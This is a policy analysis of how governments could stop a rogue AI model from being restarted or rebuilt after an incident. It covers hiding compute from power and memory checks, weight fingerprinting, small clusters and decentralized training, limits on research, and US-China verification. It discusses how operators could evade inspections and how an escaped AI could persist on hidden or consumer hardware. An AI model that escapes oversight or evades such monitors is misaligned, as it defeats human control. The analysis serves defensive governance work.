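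A power meter can provide the total, but only roughly. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much computation an operator could hide even from a perfect meter. The energy per operation varies with the numbers a chip is multiplying, their format and the voltage. If each declared operation could use between *a* and *b* units of energy, inspectors have to accept any total up to *b* × *D* for *D* declared operations. If the declared work uses only *a* × *D*, the operator can use the difference for hidden work. At an energy of *c* per hidden operation, that allows up to *D* × (*b* − *a*)/*c* hidden operations, plus a little more because of uncertainty about cooling and other overheads.

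For illustration, suppose declared work uses 1.0 joules per trillion operations, inspectors would accept a figure of 1.4, and hidden work uses 0.8. The operator could then hide half as much work as it declared. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

Kimpson and colleagues found that inspectors using power readings from Nvidia A100s could not, in the worst case, rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41 per cent. If inspectors could also repeat the declared work under the same conditions, and the operator accepted the tightest further restrictions, the most hidden work they could not rule out fell to 5.9 per cent.

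If the same limit held at a site with 100,000 H100s, 5.9 per cent would be 5,900 chips. These would take nearly three years to match the largest training run of 2025. But they would need only about two days for a run of 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the draft agreement bans training, and they could run 368 copies of Llama. Power accounting can therefore help inspectors detect a secret frontier project, but it is almost useless for finding a surviving copy of a banned model.

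Memory is a better constraint on inference, because a model has to be in memory to run at a useful speed. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and the full-precision version of Llama fills 810. The remaining 470 gigabytes hold the conversations that the server is processing, but they could also hold a second model with as many parameters, compressed to 405 gigabytes. Inspectors therefore have to check what the memory contains as well as how much is in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest that flexHEG's guarantee processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work.

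Inspectors might also fill the spare memory with random data and later ask for a fingerprint of it, which the chip could calculate only if it had kept all the data. Computer scientists call this a proof of secure erasure. It would leave no room for a second model, but it would take memory away from lawful customers. An operator could also store a banned model's weights on a drive until the check was over, so checks would have to be frequent and unannounced. Memory accounting can show at most that nothing else fits beside the declared model. Inspectors would still have to compare outputs to confirm that the declared model is the approved one.

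### Recognising an altered copy by its weights

If inspectors can read the files on a site's drives and chips, they can search for the banned model directly, including copies that nobody is running. They can find exact copies by comparing cryptographic fingerprints. To find altered copies, they need a way to measure how similar two models are. Researchers have developed such methods mainly to help companies prove that someone has stolen their model.

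*SELF* (2025) describes a measure based on singular values and eigenvalues, which are numbers that summarise a table of weights. Singular values stay the same if someone only reorders the table's rows. In tests on Llama 2 7B and six versions that developers had trained further, every related model had a distance below 13, well under the threshold of 24. An older method missed some of them. The new measure also identified pruned versions, which had parts of the model removed.

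Pruned models are hard to identify by comparing weights directly. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), one such measure showed almost no resemblance between models after pruning, and another never gave a similarity above 0.58. The paper's own method, which tracks how a model's computation unfolds, gave a similarity close to 1 for every version that had only been trained further.

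Inspectors who can question a model but not read its weights would have to rely on its answers. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) presents a method for identifying a model this way, tested on families of models with between 135 million and 8 billion weights. A developer can also insert a mark by training the model to give a particular response to a particular prompt. In *FPEdit* (2025), more than 90 per cent of such marks survived on average after pruning removed 5 to 20 per cent of a model's structure, and ordinary user queries never set them off. The developer has to insert the mark before the model escapes, so governments that wanted this option would have to require it before an incident.

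Most of these tests used models far smaller than a frontier system, so they are encouraging but limited evidence. The measures that compare weights also can't link a model to an imitation trained only on its answers, because the two share no weights. Even with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, inspectors who screened 10,000 lawful models would wrongly identify about 100 as relatives of the banned one.

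Fingerprints that summarise a model's weights have a practical advantage after an incident, because inspectors can keep the fingerprint and destroy the model. Comparing a suspect model's answers with the banned model's would require keeping a working copy of the banned model, or at least a good record of its answers.

### Checking without seeing secrets

An operator will not want foreign inspectors to read its weights, code or customers' conversations. The Oxford report proposes a neutral data centre that both sides jointly build, inspect and guard. The operator sends its encrypted records there, and the inspectors send their tests. The centre's computers confirm that the records match the earlier commitments, run the tests and release only the result, so neither side sees what the other sent. To check for a banned model, the inspectors could send a set of fingerprints and receive a yes or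 no for each job.

The commitments have to come from hardware that the operator can't manipulate. Some leading AI chips already support confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while the chip works on it and can certify which program ran. The Oxford report's other option is for new devices, installed in the site's network equipment, to make commitments about all the traffic. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, and call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

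Purely mathematical methods would avoid the need for trusted hardware. In a zero-knowledge proof, the operator proves that it ran a particular model without revealing the weights or the conversation. These proofs are too slow to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues report that one system takes about 30 minutes per token for a Llama model with 13 billion weights, or roughly 41 days for a 2,000-token answer.

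Inspectors would have to protect power readings too, even though these contain no text or weights. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and even the weights of neural networks. But a meter that takes two readings a second for a whole building presumably reveals much less than a probe that takes ten million a second from one chip.

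The neutral data centre would need the weights of every approved model to recompute jobs, so a single break-in could expose several companies' most valuable files. It would also handle users' conversations, though only those in the sample. Their privacy is best protected when software makes every decision. The Oxford report leaves open whether people should step in when the results are ambiguous, but with several false alarms a day, somebody would probably have to look at the underlying records quite often.

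### How soon inspectors could rely on these checks

The three main reports on verification are all cautiously optimistic about declared data centres. Scher and Thiergart think that countries could probably verify many agreements even if they had to start very soon, but only with great political will, because most of the methods need years of research. Until then, physical inspections would often have to replace the missing technology. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification. One is inside the chips, two use external devices, and three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get round the technical layers until research has made substantial progress.

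The Oxford report gives the clearest timetable. It rates rules on data centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. This rating rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can spread training over many small sites and that algorithms improve quickly. The report estimates that external devices might take only several months of focused work.

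The agreement between the three reports is weaker evidence than it appears, because Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage each worked on two of them. The 2026 experiments give more independent support for one part of the case. Scher and Thiergart had expected that classifying work by its power use would be difficult against a determined state. Detectors now do this well on single chips, but it is still unknown whether they would do so against such an opponent. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) still described the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing further testing.

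The optimism also applies mainly to large projects. Baker and colleagues analyse only uses of thousands of chips over several months, which covers training a frontier model but not running a copy on 16 chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that most hardware mechanisms target training, and that research has not yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference. It also warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules as models gain more of their ability from computation during use.

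Scher and Thiergart explain that checking all inference of one model is harder than checking training. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors only have to show that no large block of computing is unaccounted for, but to monitor every copy of a model, they have to know everywhere it runs. Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to keep the weights from ever leaving a secure data centre and to watch that data centre closely. Like locking a model to particular chips, this has to be in place before anyone, or the AI itself, takes a copy elsewhere.

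## How little computing power a rebuild would need

Inspections, production limits and on-chip limits work best against projects that need many AI chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes only a few.

### Running a surviving copy

Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep unregistered under the draft agreement, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) proposes the same figure as a memory limit for unregistered clusters. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which leaves 280 as working memory for the text that the model is processing. An unregistered cluster could therefore run a trillion-weight model. At half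 a byte per weight, which reduces accuracy somewhat, the model would fit on a single server with eight H100s.

The best open-weight models are already about this large. Barnett puts them at around one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and thinks a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster.

The chips also have to do the arithmetic, but many newer models need less of it for their size. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a small part of the network. One such model is Marin, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere are training in public. It has 535 billion weights but uses only 23 billion for each token, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). At two FLOP per active weight, a token takes 46 billion FLOP, compared with 810 billion for Llama 3.1 405B.

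The number of copies a rogue AI would need, and the speed at which they would need to run, depend on the harm. Suppose a trillion-weight model of this kind ran on 16 H100s, and each task took up 5 gigabytes of working memory. The cluster could handle 56 tasks at once, roughly like a team of 56 very fast workers who never stop. At 50 tokens per second per task, about 15 times as fast as people speak, it would produce some 240 million tokens a day.

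One such worker might be enough to break into a poorly defended company, or to talk a laboratory technician into making something dangerous. A campaign against a whole country's infrastructure would probably take many more, especially if the defenders also had AI. The break-in at Hugging Face is the closest real evidence, but those agents had a laboratory's research computers behind them, so nobody can tell from it how few would have been enough. Chip controls could still help by making it harder for 56 workers to become thousands.

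### Models on ordinary computers

A surviving copy may not need data-centre chips. In March 2025 Apple began selling a desktop computer with up to 512 gigabytes of memory that its graphics processor can use. At half a byte per weight, a model of Marin's size would take up 268 gigabytes. Speed depends mainly on how fast the machine can read its memory, since it must read every active weight for each token. Marin's active weights would come to 11.5 gigabytes, and the machine reads at most 819 gigabytes per second, so it could write up to 71 tokens per second in a single conversation, though real speeds would be lower. The computer is far below the draft agreement's limit on computing speed, and its memory is not the high-bandwidth kind that Rahman's ceiling covers.

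People can also pool smaller machines. BigScience's *Petals*, a free program, splits a model among volunteers' GPUs so that each holds only some of the layers. It supports models as large as Llama 3.1 405B. The project reports speeds of up to six tokens per second for Llama 2 70B and up to four for Falcon 180B, both released in 2023.

Four tokens per second is slightly faster than speech, so a restarted system running at that speed would be slow only compared with other AI. This makes Gruetzemacher's example of an AI that hides in pieces on consumer devices more plausible. However, hijacked devices would be less reliable than volunteers' machines, and the traffic between them might reveal the system.

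### Altering a related model

Post-training takes much more memory than inference, because the chips have to store several extra numbers for each weight they adjust. Rahman calculates that a cluster with 1,280 gigabytes of memory could train a model of roughly 91 billion weights, or about 14 bytes per weight. Sixteen H100s have that much memory, so they could run a trillion-weight model but couldn't retrain all of it. A common shortcut, which needs far less memory, is to leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones.

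The amount of computation needed is a weaker obstacle. At the speed assumed in the draft agreement, 16 H100s would take just over four hours to fine-tune Llama on 100 million tokens. They would take 73 days to reach 10^23 FLOP, the draft's limit for post-training.

Reinforcement learning is also fairly easy to spread across distant machines, because much of the work is generating attempts at a task, which is inference. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes INTELLECT-2, a project in which more than 800 nodes (separate machines or groups of machines) helped post-train a model with 32 billion weights. The nodes that generated attempts did four times as much computation as those that adjusted the weights.

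The harder part of this route may be getting a suitable model to alter. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company was around six months behind the American leaders. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. If that lag persisted, an open-weight model of similar capability could appear within roughly six months of the rogue AI, unless governments stopped its release. That model might not share the dangerous behaviour, and anyone trying to reproduce it would still have to work out how.

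### How a training run shrinks

Open-weight developers have kept up partly by training with less computation. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and used roughly a twelfth of the training computation, yet it matched or beat Llama on most of the tests in DeepSeek's own report. Such improvements, called algorithmic progress, come from better model designs, data and training methods.

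If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor *r* each year, a run that takes *C* FLOP today will take *C*/*r*^*t* after *t* years. The draft agreement uses a 2024 estimate that *r* is 3. A run of 10^24 FLOP would then shrink to 10^22 when 3^*t* = 100, which gives *t* = log 100 / log 3, or about 4.2 years. By then, a developer could match a model at the draft's upper limit with a run small enough to need no permission. On 16 H100s, the run would take a week instead of two years.

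Other estimates of *r* vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six, also from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for newer models that match older ones with less computation, and finds yearly reductions of twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. However, it has few examples and calls the method "quite unreliable". Barnett cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold. The highest is close to MIRI's figure for developers catching up with the frontier.

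A rule-breaker with a small hidden cluster would finish soonest by waiting for better methods before starting. If a run would take *T* years with today's methods, and better methods divide that time by *r* each year, a developer who starts after *t* years finishes after *t* + *T*/*r*^*t* years. The earliest possible finish is after (1 + ln(*T* ln *r*))/ln *r* years. The last column below gives this time for 16 H100s training a model as capable as the largest of 2025, for which *T* is about 1,000 years.

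| Yearly fall in computation | Basis | 10^24 FLOP shrinks to 10^22 | Earliest finish on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Rahman's assumption if governments restrict research | 11.4 years | 17.3 years |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 10-fold | Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.0 years | 3.8 years |
| 60-fold | Highest estimate cited by Barnett | 1.1 years | 2.3 years |

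These times may be too short, because algorithmic progress may help small clusters less than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Developers' computing budgets grew about fourfold a year, so the gains may have come more from larger runs than from a steady supply of new ideas. The evidence involves extrapolation, but if the finding is right, limits on training runs would also slow algorithmic progress.

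AI systems that do AI research could instead speed up progress. The threefold estimate dates from early 2024, so it doesn't include any acceleration since then. If AI doubled the pace, the 4.2 years would become 2.1. Scher and colleagues warn of a feedback loop that could produce much more capable systems within months or a couple of years.

A surviving copy might even do the research itself. Barnett points out that a model able to automate AI research could drive progress through inference alone. A copy running on a hidden cluster too small to train a successor today might therefore discover how to train one there. But it would have few chips for experiments, which could slow it considerably if progress depends on large runs.

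### Training across distant sites

A developer could also combine many small clusters. Ordinary internet connections used to be too slow for this, because the machines have to exchange updates to the weights as they train. Epoch AI calculates that a simple version of this training would take 5,000 years for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size. Newer methods reduce the data exchanged by letting each site train for many steps between updates and by compressing what it sends.

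Distance between sites hardly slows training if they have fast connections. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights on 3,072 GPUs split between two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96 per cent of the speed of a single site.

Two projects in 2026 trained models over ordinary internet links. In March, *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) described a model with 72 billion weights that anyone with enough hardware could help to train. The model answered 67.1 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 per cent for Llama 2 70B, which was then almost three years old. It did slightly worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. In July, *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reported a 40-day training run for the smaller Pluralis-8B, mostly on consumer GPUs. Each participant held only part of the model.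 Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but the run still achieved 63 per cent of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster.

The table compares these projects with Marin, whose main training was due to finish on 1 December. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the hardware and amount of computation for Marin.

| Model | Hardware | Training computation | Fraction of the largest run of 2025 |
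|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 330 contributed nodes, mostly consumer GPUs | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 1/19,000 |
| Covenant-72B | Participants with at least eight Nvidia B200s each | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 1/1,000 |
| Marin 535B | 792 data-centre GPUs | 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 1/185 |

Both internet projects exceeded the level at which the draft agreement requires approval, but stayed below the level it bans. Each participant in Covenant-72B would have had to register, because their eight B200s do the work of about 18 H100s. The draft counts chips that work together on one job as a single cluster, but the owners of single gaming cards in the other project would have been much harder to find.

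Rahman concludes that a well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed training limit by spreading the work over unregistered clusters, though at much greater cost. The simulations behind this conclusion extrapolate well beyond any completed run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade.

Epoch AI found that the computation used to train models over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. But it doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips to catch up this decade. Covenant-72B supports that doubt, since it falls within the range Epoch AI had already given for earlier projects.

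To recreate a stopped AI after an incident, though, a network has to match only that AI, not the frontier, and the AI's level stays fixed while methods improve. Epoch AI estimates that a network with the peak computing power of Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is 20 times the draft's upper limit and about half of what training Llama 3.1 405B required.

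### Restricting research

Algorithmic progress could weaken the limits on computation, so Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training outside monitored sites, alternatives to machine learning, and better AI chips. Officials would allow some of this research under monitoring and ban anyone from carrying out, funding, teaching or publishing the rest. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

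They also argue that a single invention can bring years of progress at once. The transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' worth at the threefold yearly rate. A different kind of AI might also need far fewer chips from the start. Barnett adds that algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse. Governments may eventually find stray chips, but they can't erase knowledge of a published method.

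An imperfect ban could still be useful. After corresponding with the drafters, Rahman assumed that a ban would slow progress to 1.5-fold a year, which would extend the 4.2 years to 11.4. But slower progress would also make a long secret training run less likely to be obsolete before it finishes. Rahman estimates that a rule-breaker might then be willing to train for two years, compared with about four and a half months at today's pace.

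Scher and colleagues think officials could enforce the ban because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Officials could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as they did with former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

The most obvious objection to a ban on AI research is that governments would be censoring science. American law already treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private. The courts have not settled whether this violates the constitutional protection of free speech. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on AI research would restrict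 much more ordinary work, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant knowledge is already widespread in private companies.

Openness also has safety benefits. The Marin team publishes its code, data and failed experiments as it goes, and Open Athena argues that AI research suffers if outsiders can't inspect and test the systems. After an incident, honest developers would need to know what caused the flaw so they could avoid it, but the same explanation could help someone recreate it. Governments could publish tests for the flaw and keep the method of producing it secret, if investigators could separate the two.

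Enforcement would be difficult even with public support. Barnett notes that researchers could move to countries that refuse monitoring, and that states unwilling to open military data centres may also refuse access to classified research. If AI systems do the research, tracking people achieves much less. Barnett and colleagues rated the technological readiness of tracking researchers as high, but that of defining and monitoring the prohibited research as only medium.

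### Protecting the weights

Better security for weights raises fewer objections, but it has to be in place before a model leaks. Developers can't simply prove afterwards that they have deleted everything, which Barnett calls "an unsolved problem". He explains that ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves many intermediate versions. A developer could also secretly extract the weights from its own secure hardware more easily than an outsider could. Once a developer has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett would at least monitor its inference and watch for leaks, while accepting that a copy might already have leaked.

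After an incident, securing the weights of earlier versions of the banned model and of similar unreleased models would still be worthwhile. Barnett and colleagues rated weight security as medium for readiness and limits on open release as high. Forbidding a release is technically simple, but every country with a capable developer would have to do it. Researchers and small companies would also lose new models they could run and adapt themselves, including many that posed no danger.

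### How much time chip controls would buy

Controlling chips could delay a newly trained system with the old flaw by years. If the computation needed fell threefold a year, someone with 16 hidden H100s would need at least 7.3 years to match the largest model of 2025. With 1,000 hidden H100s, the same formula gives 3.5 years, or two years if the computation needed fell tenfold a year. Restrictions on research could lengthen all these times, and a large network of small clusters could shorten them.

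Chip controls would do much less to delay the creation of an altered relative of the banned model. Anyone who already had suitable weights might need only hours or weeks to make one, on a cluster small enough to escape registration. Keeping those weights out of circulation would probably cause more delay than any limit on hardware would.

A hidden copy or a leaked file could be restarted with almost no delay, because the necessary machines are already in offices and homes. Chip controls could not prevent the first copy from starting, but they could limit how many copies ran and how fast they worked, which might keep an outbreak small enough to stop.

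## Whether rival governments would accept and enforce the rules

Controls on chips work only where governments apply them, and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are rivals. Neither lets the other inspect its AI data centres. A disaster might change this, as supporters of inspections often expect, but it would also give each government new reasons to suspect the other.

### Whether an incident would create the will

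The break-ins of 2026 give some idea of how governments and companies react to a much smaller scare. By early October the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for slower development of frontier AI (Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, 2026). In September the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. But the break-ins killed nobody, and the response has been mostly appeals and talks.

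American voters would probably not oppose stricter rules. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 per cent preferred faster development. The survey predates the break-ins, so support may have grown since. But people who support rules in general may not support foreign inspectors or data centre closures.

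Experts on American policy were more pessimistic. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US-based experts in January and February 2025 to rate the desirability and feasibility of 11 categories of measures. They used the Delphi method, in which experts can revise their ratings between rounds after seeing the group's answers. After three rounds, the experts considered most of the measures uncertain on both counts, and they had grown more sceptical about feasibility. They thought voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks were the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least. They also thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely within five to ten years.

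Compulsory chip registers and inspections resemble the measures at the bottom of that ranking. However, the experts answered more than a year before the Hugging Face break-in, and they were judging how American law might prevent a catastrophe, not what rival states might agree to after one. Their pessimism is better evidence that governments won't adopt strict rules in advance than that they would reject them afterwards. If governments do wait, negotiators would have to start almost from nothing while the authorities were still containing the AI.

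### RAND's exercise on a rogue AI

Smith and colleagues explored what American officials might do during such a crisis. They ran the same two-hour scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis.

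In the first turn, participants learnt that a massive cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence agencies reported similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learnt that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking control of factories. The agents' motives were unknown, and they did not communicate.

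The discussion centred on who was responsible because each answer called for a different response. Participants said an attack by China would be an act of war, and the United States would have to move quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, participants wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while cooperating closely with it. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

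In the exercise, the organisers told everyone that the AI had escaped, but real governments would have to convince each other. If an American company had built the AI, China might suspect that the escape was a cover story for an American weapon. Governments would face the same doubt if the AI were rebuilt, since an attack by the banned model could come from a surviving copy, criminals or a state that had secretly kept the file.

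All four groups thought cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI, and they wanted a back channel (a discreet line of communication) set up beforehand. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis. These aims conflict, because military moves meant to deter other states can look like preparations for an attack.

Participants also saw value in capturing versions of the AI to study. This is sensible but would complicate a ban, because a government that studies a captured copy possesses a banned model. An agreement would have to either forbid such copies or confine them to a place that both sides guard.

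The exercise is only modest evidence about lasting rules, because nobody played the Chinese government and each session ended before anyone had to negotiate an inspection. It does suggest that American officials would seek China's help early if they were confident that China hadn't caused the attack.

### What each government would need to know

Suppose the rogue AI came from an American company and the authorities have stopped it. The two governments would then have different worries.

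| Subject | What the United States would want to know about China | What China would want to know about the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The banned model | Whether Chinese spies or companies had stolen a copy | Whether the developer or an American agency had kept one |
| Chips | How many China makes itself, and how many smugglers have brought in | How many American companies operate, including in other countries |
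| Related models | Whether a Chinese developer is about to publish a similar model | What unreleased models American laboratories hold |
| Secret sites | Whether military data centres are running the model | The same |

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on an explanation by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman of why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but that access may also reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a later war.

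Daley examines a fairly modest agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. Companies would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint secretariat would compare them with chip inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong. Development could continue, since each side would promise only to warn the other. Daley thinks such a bargain is most plausible when neither country can be sure that a lead would last. A country that expected permanent dominance would gain little by giving warning.

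An incident could make an agreement between the two governments more likely, since an AI that nobody controls gives neither country a lead. But a government that believed it could control a captured copy might see an advantage in keeping one. The governments' willingness to open their data centres therefore depends partly on what investigators conclude about the cause. A government could be tempted to keep a corrected version if the cause was a simple mistake, whereas keeping the model would look foolish if it had a flaw that nobody knew how to remove.

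Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work together on this problem. Shih and colleagues, in a paper published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026, discuss how to turn broad goals into claims the other side can check. "Our AI is under control" is too vague to check, but "no declared data centre in our country is running this model" can at least be tested. They distinguish three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. For a banned model, oversight might mean inspectors in data centres, proof might mean cryptographic records of which models ran there, and infrastructure might mean network equipment that both countries trust.

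Shih and colleagues also recommend research on verification that both countries can trust, which matters because neither government is likely to accept a monitoring device that only the other has designed. Their paper shows that researchers from both countries can discuss the details before a crisis, though it does not commit either government to anything.

### Three inspections or seven

A dispute over inspections can shape an agreement, as happened with nuclear testing. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect explosions in the air, but seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet government feared that inspectors would spy.

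American negotiators had once asked for about 20 visits a year, but by early 1963 they were asking for seven. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three and believed from earlier conversations that the Americans would accept that. The two sides also disagreed about how the inspections would work. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate, rather than the results of technical calculations.

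With either three or seven inspections a year, random checks would probably have missed a secret test in any single year. Suppose 100 suspicious tremors occurred each year and one of them was a secret test. Inspectors choosing sites at random would have a 3 per cent chance of finding it with three visits and a 7 per cent chance with seven. If the cheating continued for ten years, the chance of catching it at least once would be 1 − 0.97^10, or 26 per cent, with three visits a year and 52 per cent with seven. Intelligence would have helped inspectors choose sites, so these figures are probably too low. The value of the draft AI treaty's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in each country would likewise depend on how many suspicious sites there were and how well intelligence guided the inspectors.

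The negotiators never resolved their disagreement. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect cheating from a distance. The treaty did not ban underground tests, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on to carry out more than a thousand of them.

A treaty on a banned AI model could easily turn out the same way. Governments might agree to inspect large data centres but leave out the clusters of 16 chips where a surviving copy would most likely run.

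Trust in verification later improved. In 1988 each superpower let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. In 1990 a treaty limiting the size of underground tests took effect, 16 years after the two countries had signed it. A 1996 treaty that would ban all tests is still not in force.

Daley and the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda draw somewhat different lessons from this history. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) argues that although technology limited nuclear verification, the main obstacles were political. He expects the same to be true of AI and advises experts to do the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely. Daley doubts that better technology would solve the problem. Better analysis of a site's records makes cheating easier to detect, but it also lets inspectors infer more secrets, so the host may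 restrict access. Domestic opponents can then point to the remaining doubt and demand more assurance.

Both arguments seem right, but they apply at different times. Governments would have little time to invent monitoring equipment after an incident, so Panda's advice to prepare is sound. Daley's warning would matter more once the emergency had passed and each government began to worry about its secrets again.

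Panda also distinguishes two kinds of verification that AI researchers often confuse. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nuclear material inside a country stays in civilian use, while arms control treaties let states check one another's weapons. Preventing a rebuild would require both, because inspectors would have to catch companies and criminals that hide a copy from their own government, as well as governments that hide one from other governments. A government will usually help inspectors catch companies and criminals, since it wants to catch them too, but it may obstruct checks on itself.

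He also warns against planning only for the worst case, because fear of what a rival might be doing can encourage damaging reactions. That advice is hard to follow when one missed copy could restart the AI, but a government could reasonably accept some risk of a few hidden servers if it was confident that nobody was running the model on thousands of chips.

### Enforcement and countries that stay outside

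Goldstein and Salib argue that China won't accept a deal to slow AI if it would remain permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to encourage a mutual deal. A ban on one named model should be easier for China to accept because it wouldn't lock China into second place, as wider limits on training would if they took effect while American companies were ahead.

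China can also retaliate against trade pressure, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The American threat to withhold chips may be weakening too. After the leaders' meeting in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they could buy under licence, because China was building its own supply (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He thought China was many years behind, in which case the threat would still have some effect, but less each year.

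MIRI proposes rewards for countries that join an agreement and escalating penalties for those that stay out. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones with the cost. Non-members would lose access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and members could ban imports of their AI services. A country that moved towards superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyberattacks on its project, and finally the seizure or disabling of its hardware. The table gives rough judgements of how quickly each measure could work against a country that sheltered a banned model.

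| Measure | Likely time to take effect | Main weakness against a rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Shared computing for members | Months or years | Won't win over a state that wants the banned model |
| Refusal to sell chips and equipment | Years | Existing chips keep working |
| Trade and visa restrictions | Months or years | Little effect on a country that is already isolated |
| Cyberattack on the project | Days or weeks, once located | The operator may have other copies |
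| Seizing or destroying hardware | Hours or days, once located | Other copies may exist, and it could start a war |

The slower measures are safer, but a leaked model can start running within hours, so sanctions would work mainly as a threat made in advance. MIRI cites North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and suffered crippling sanctions for developing nuclear weapons. This shows that most of the world can agree on a punishment, but North Korea kept its weapons. MIRI also cites Iran, whose nuclear programme other states have repeatedly sabotaged, but two servers are far harder to find than a uranium plant.

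MIRI argues that the coalition could succeed without every country joining, because few companies can make advanced chips or the equipment for producing them. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, nobody outside could realistically build the most advanced AI hardware, and non-members' existing chips would gradually wear out. The argument is strong for training, but it depends on how many chips are outside the coalition when the rules begin.

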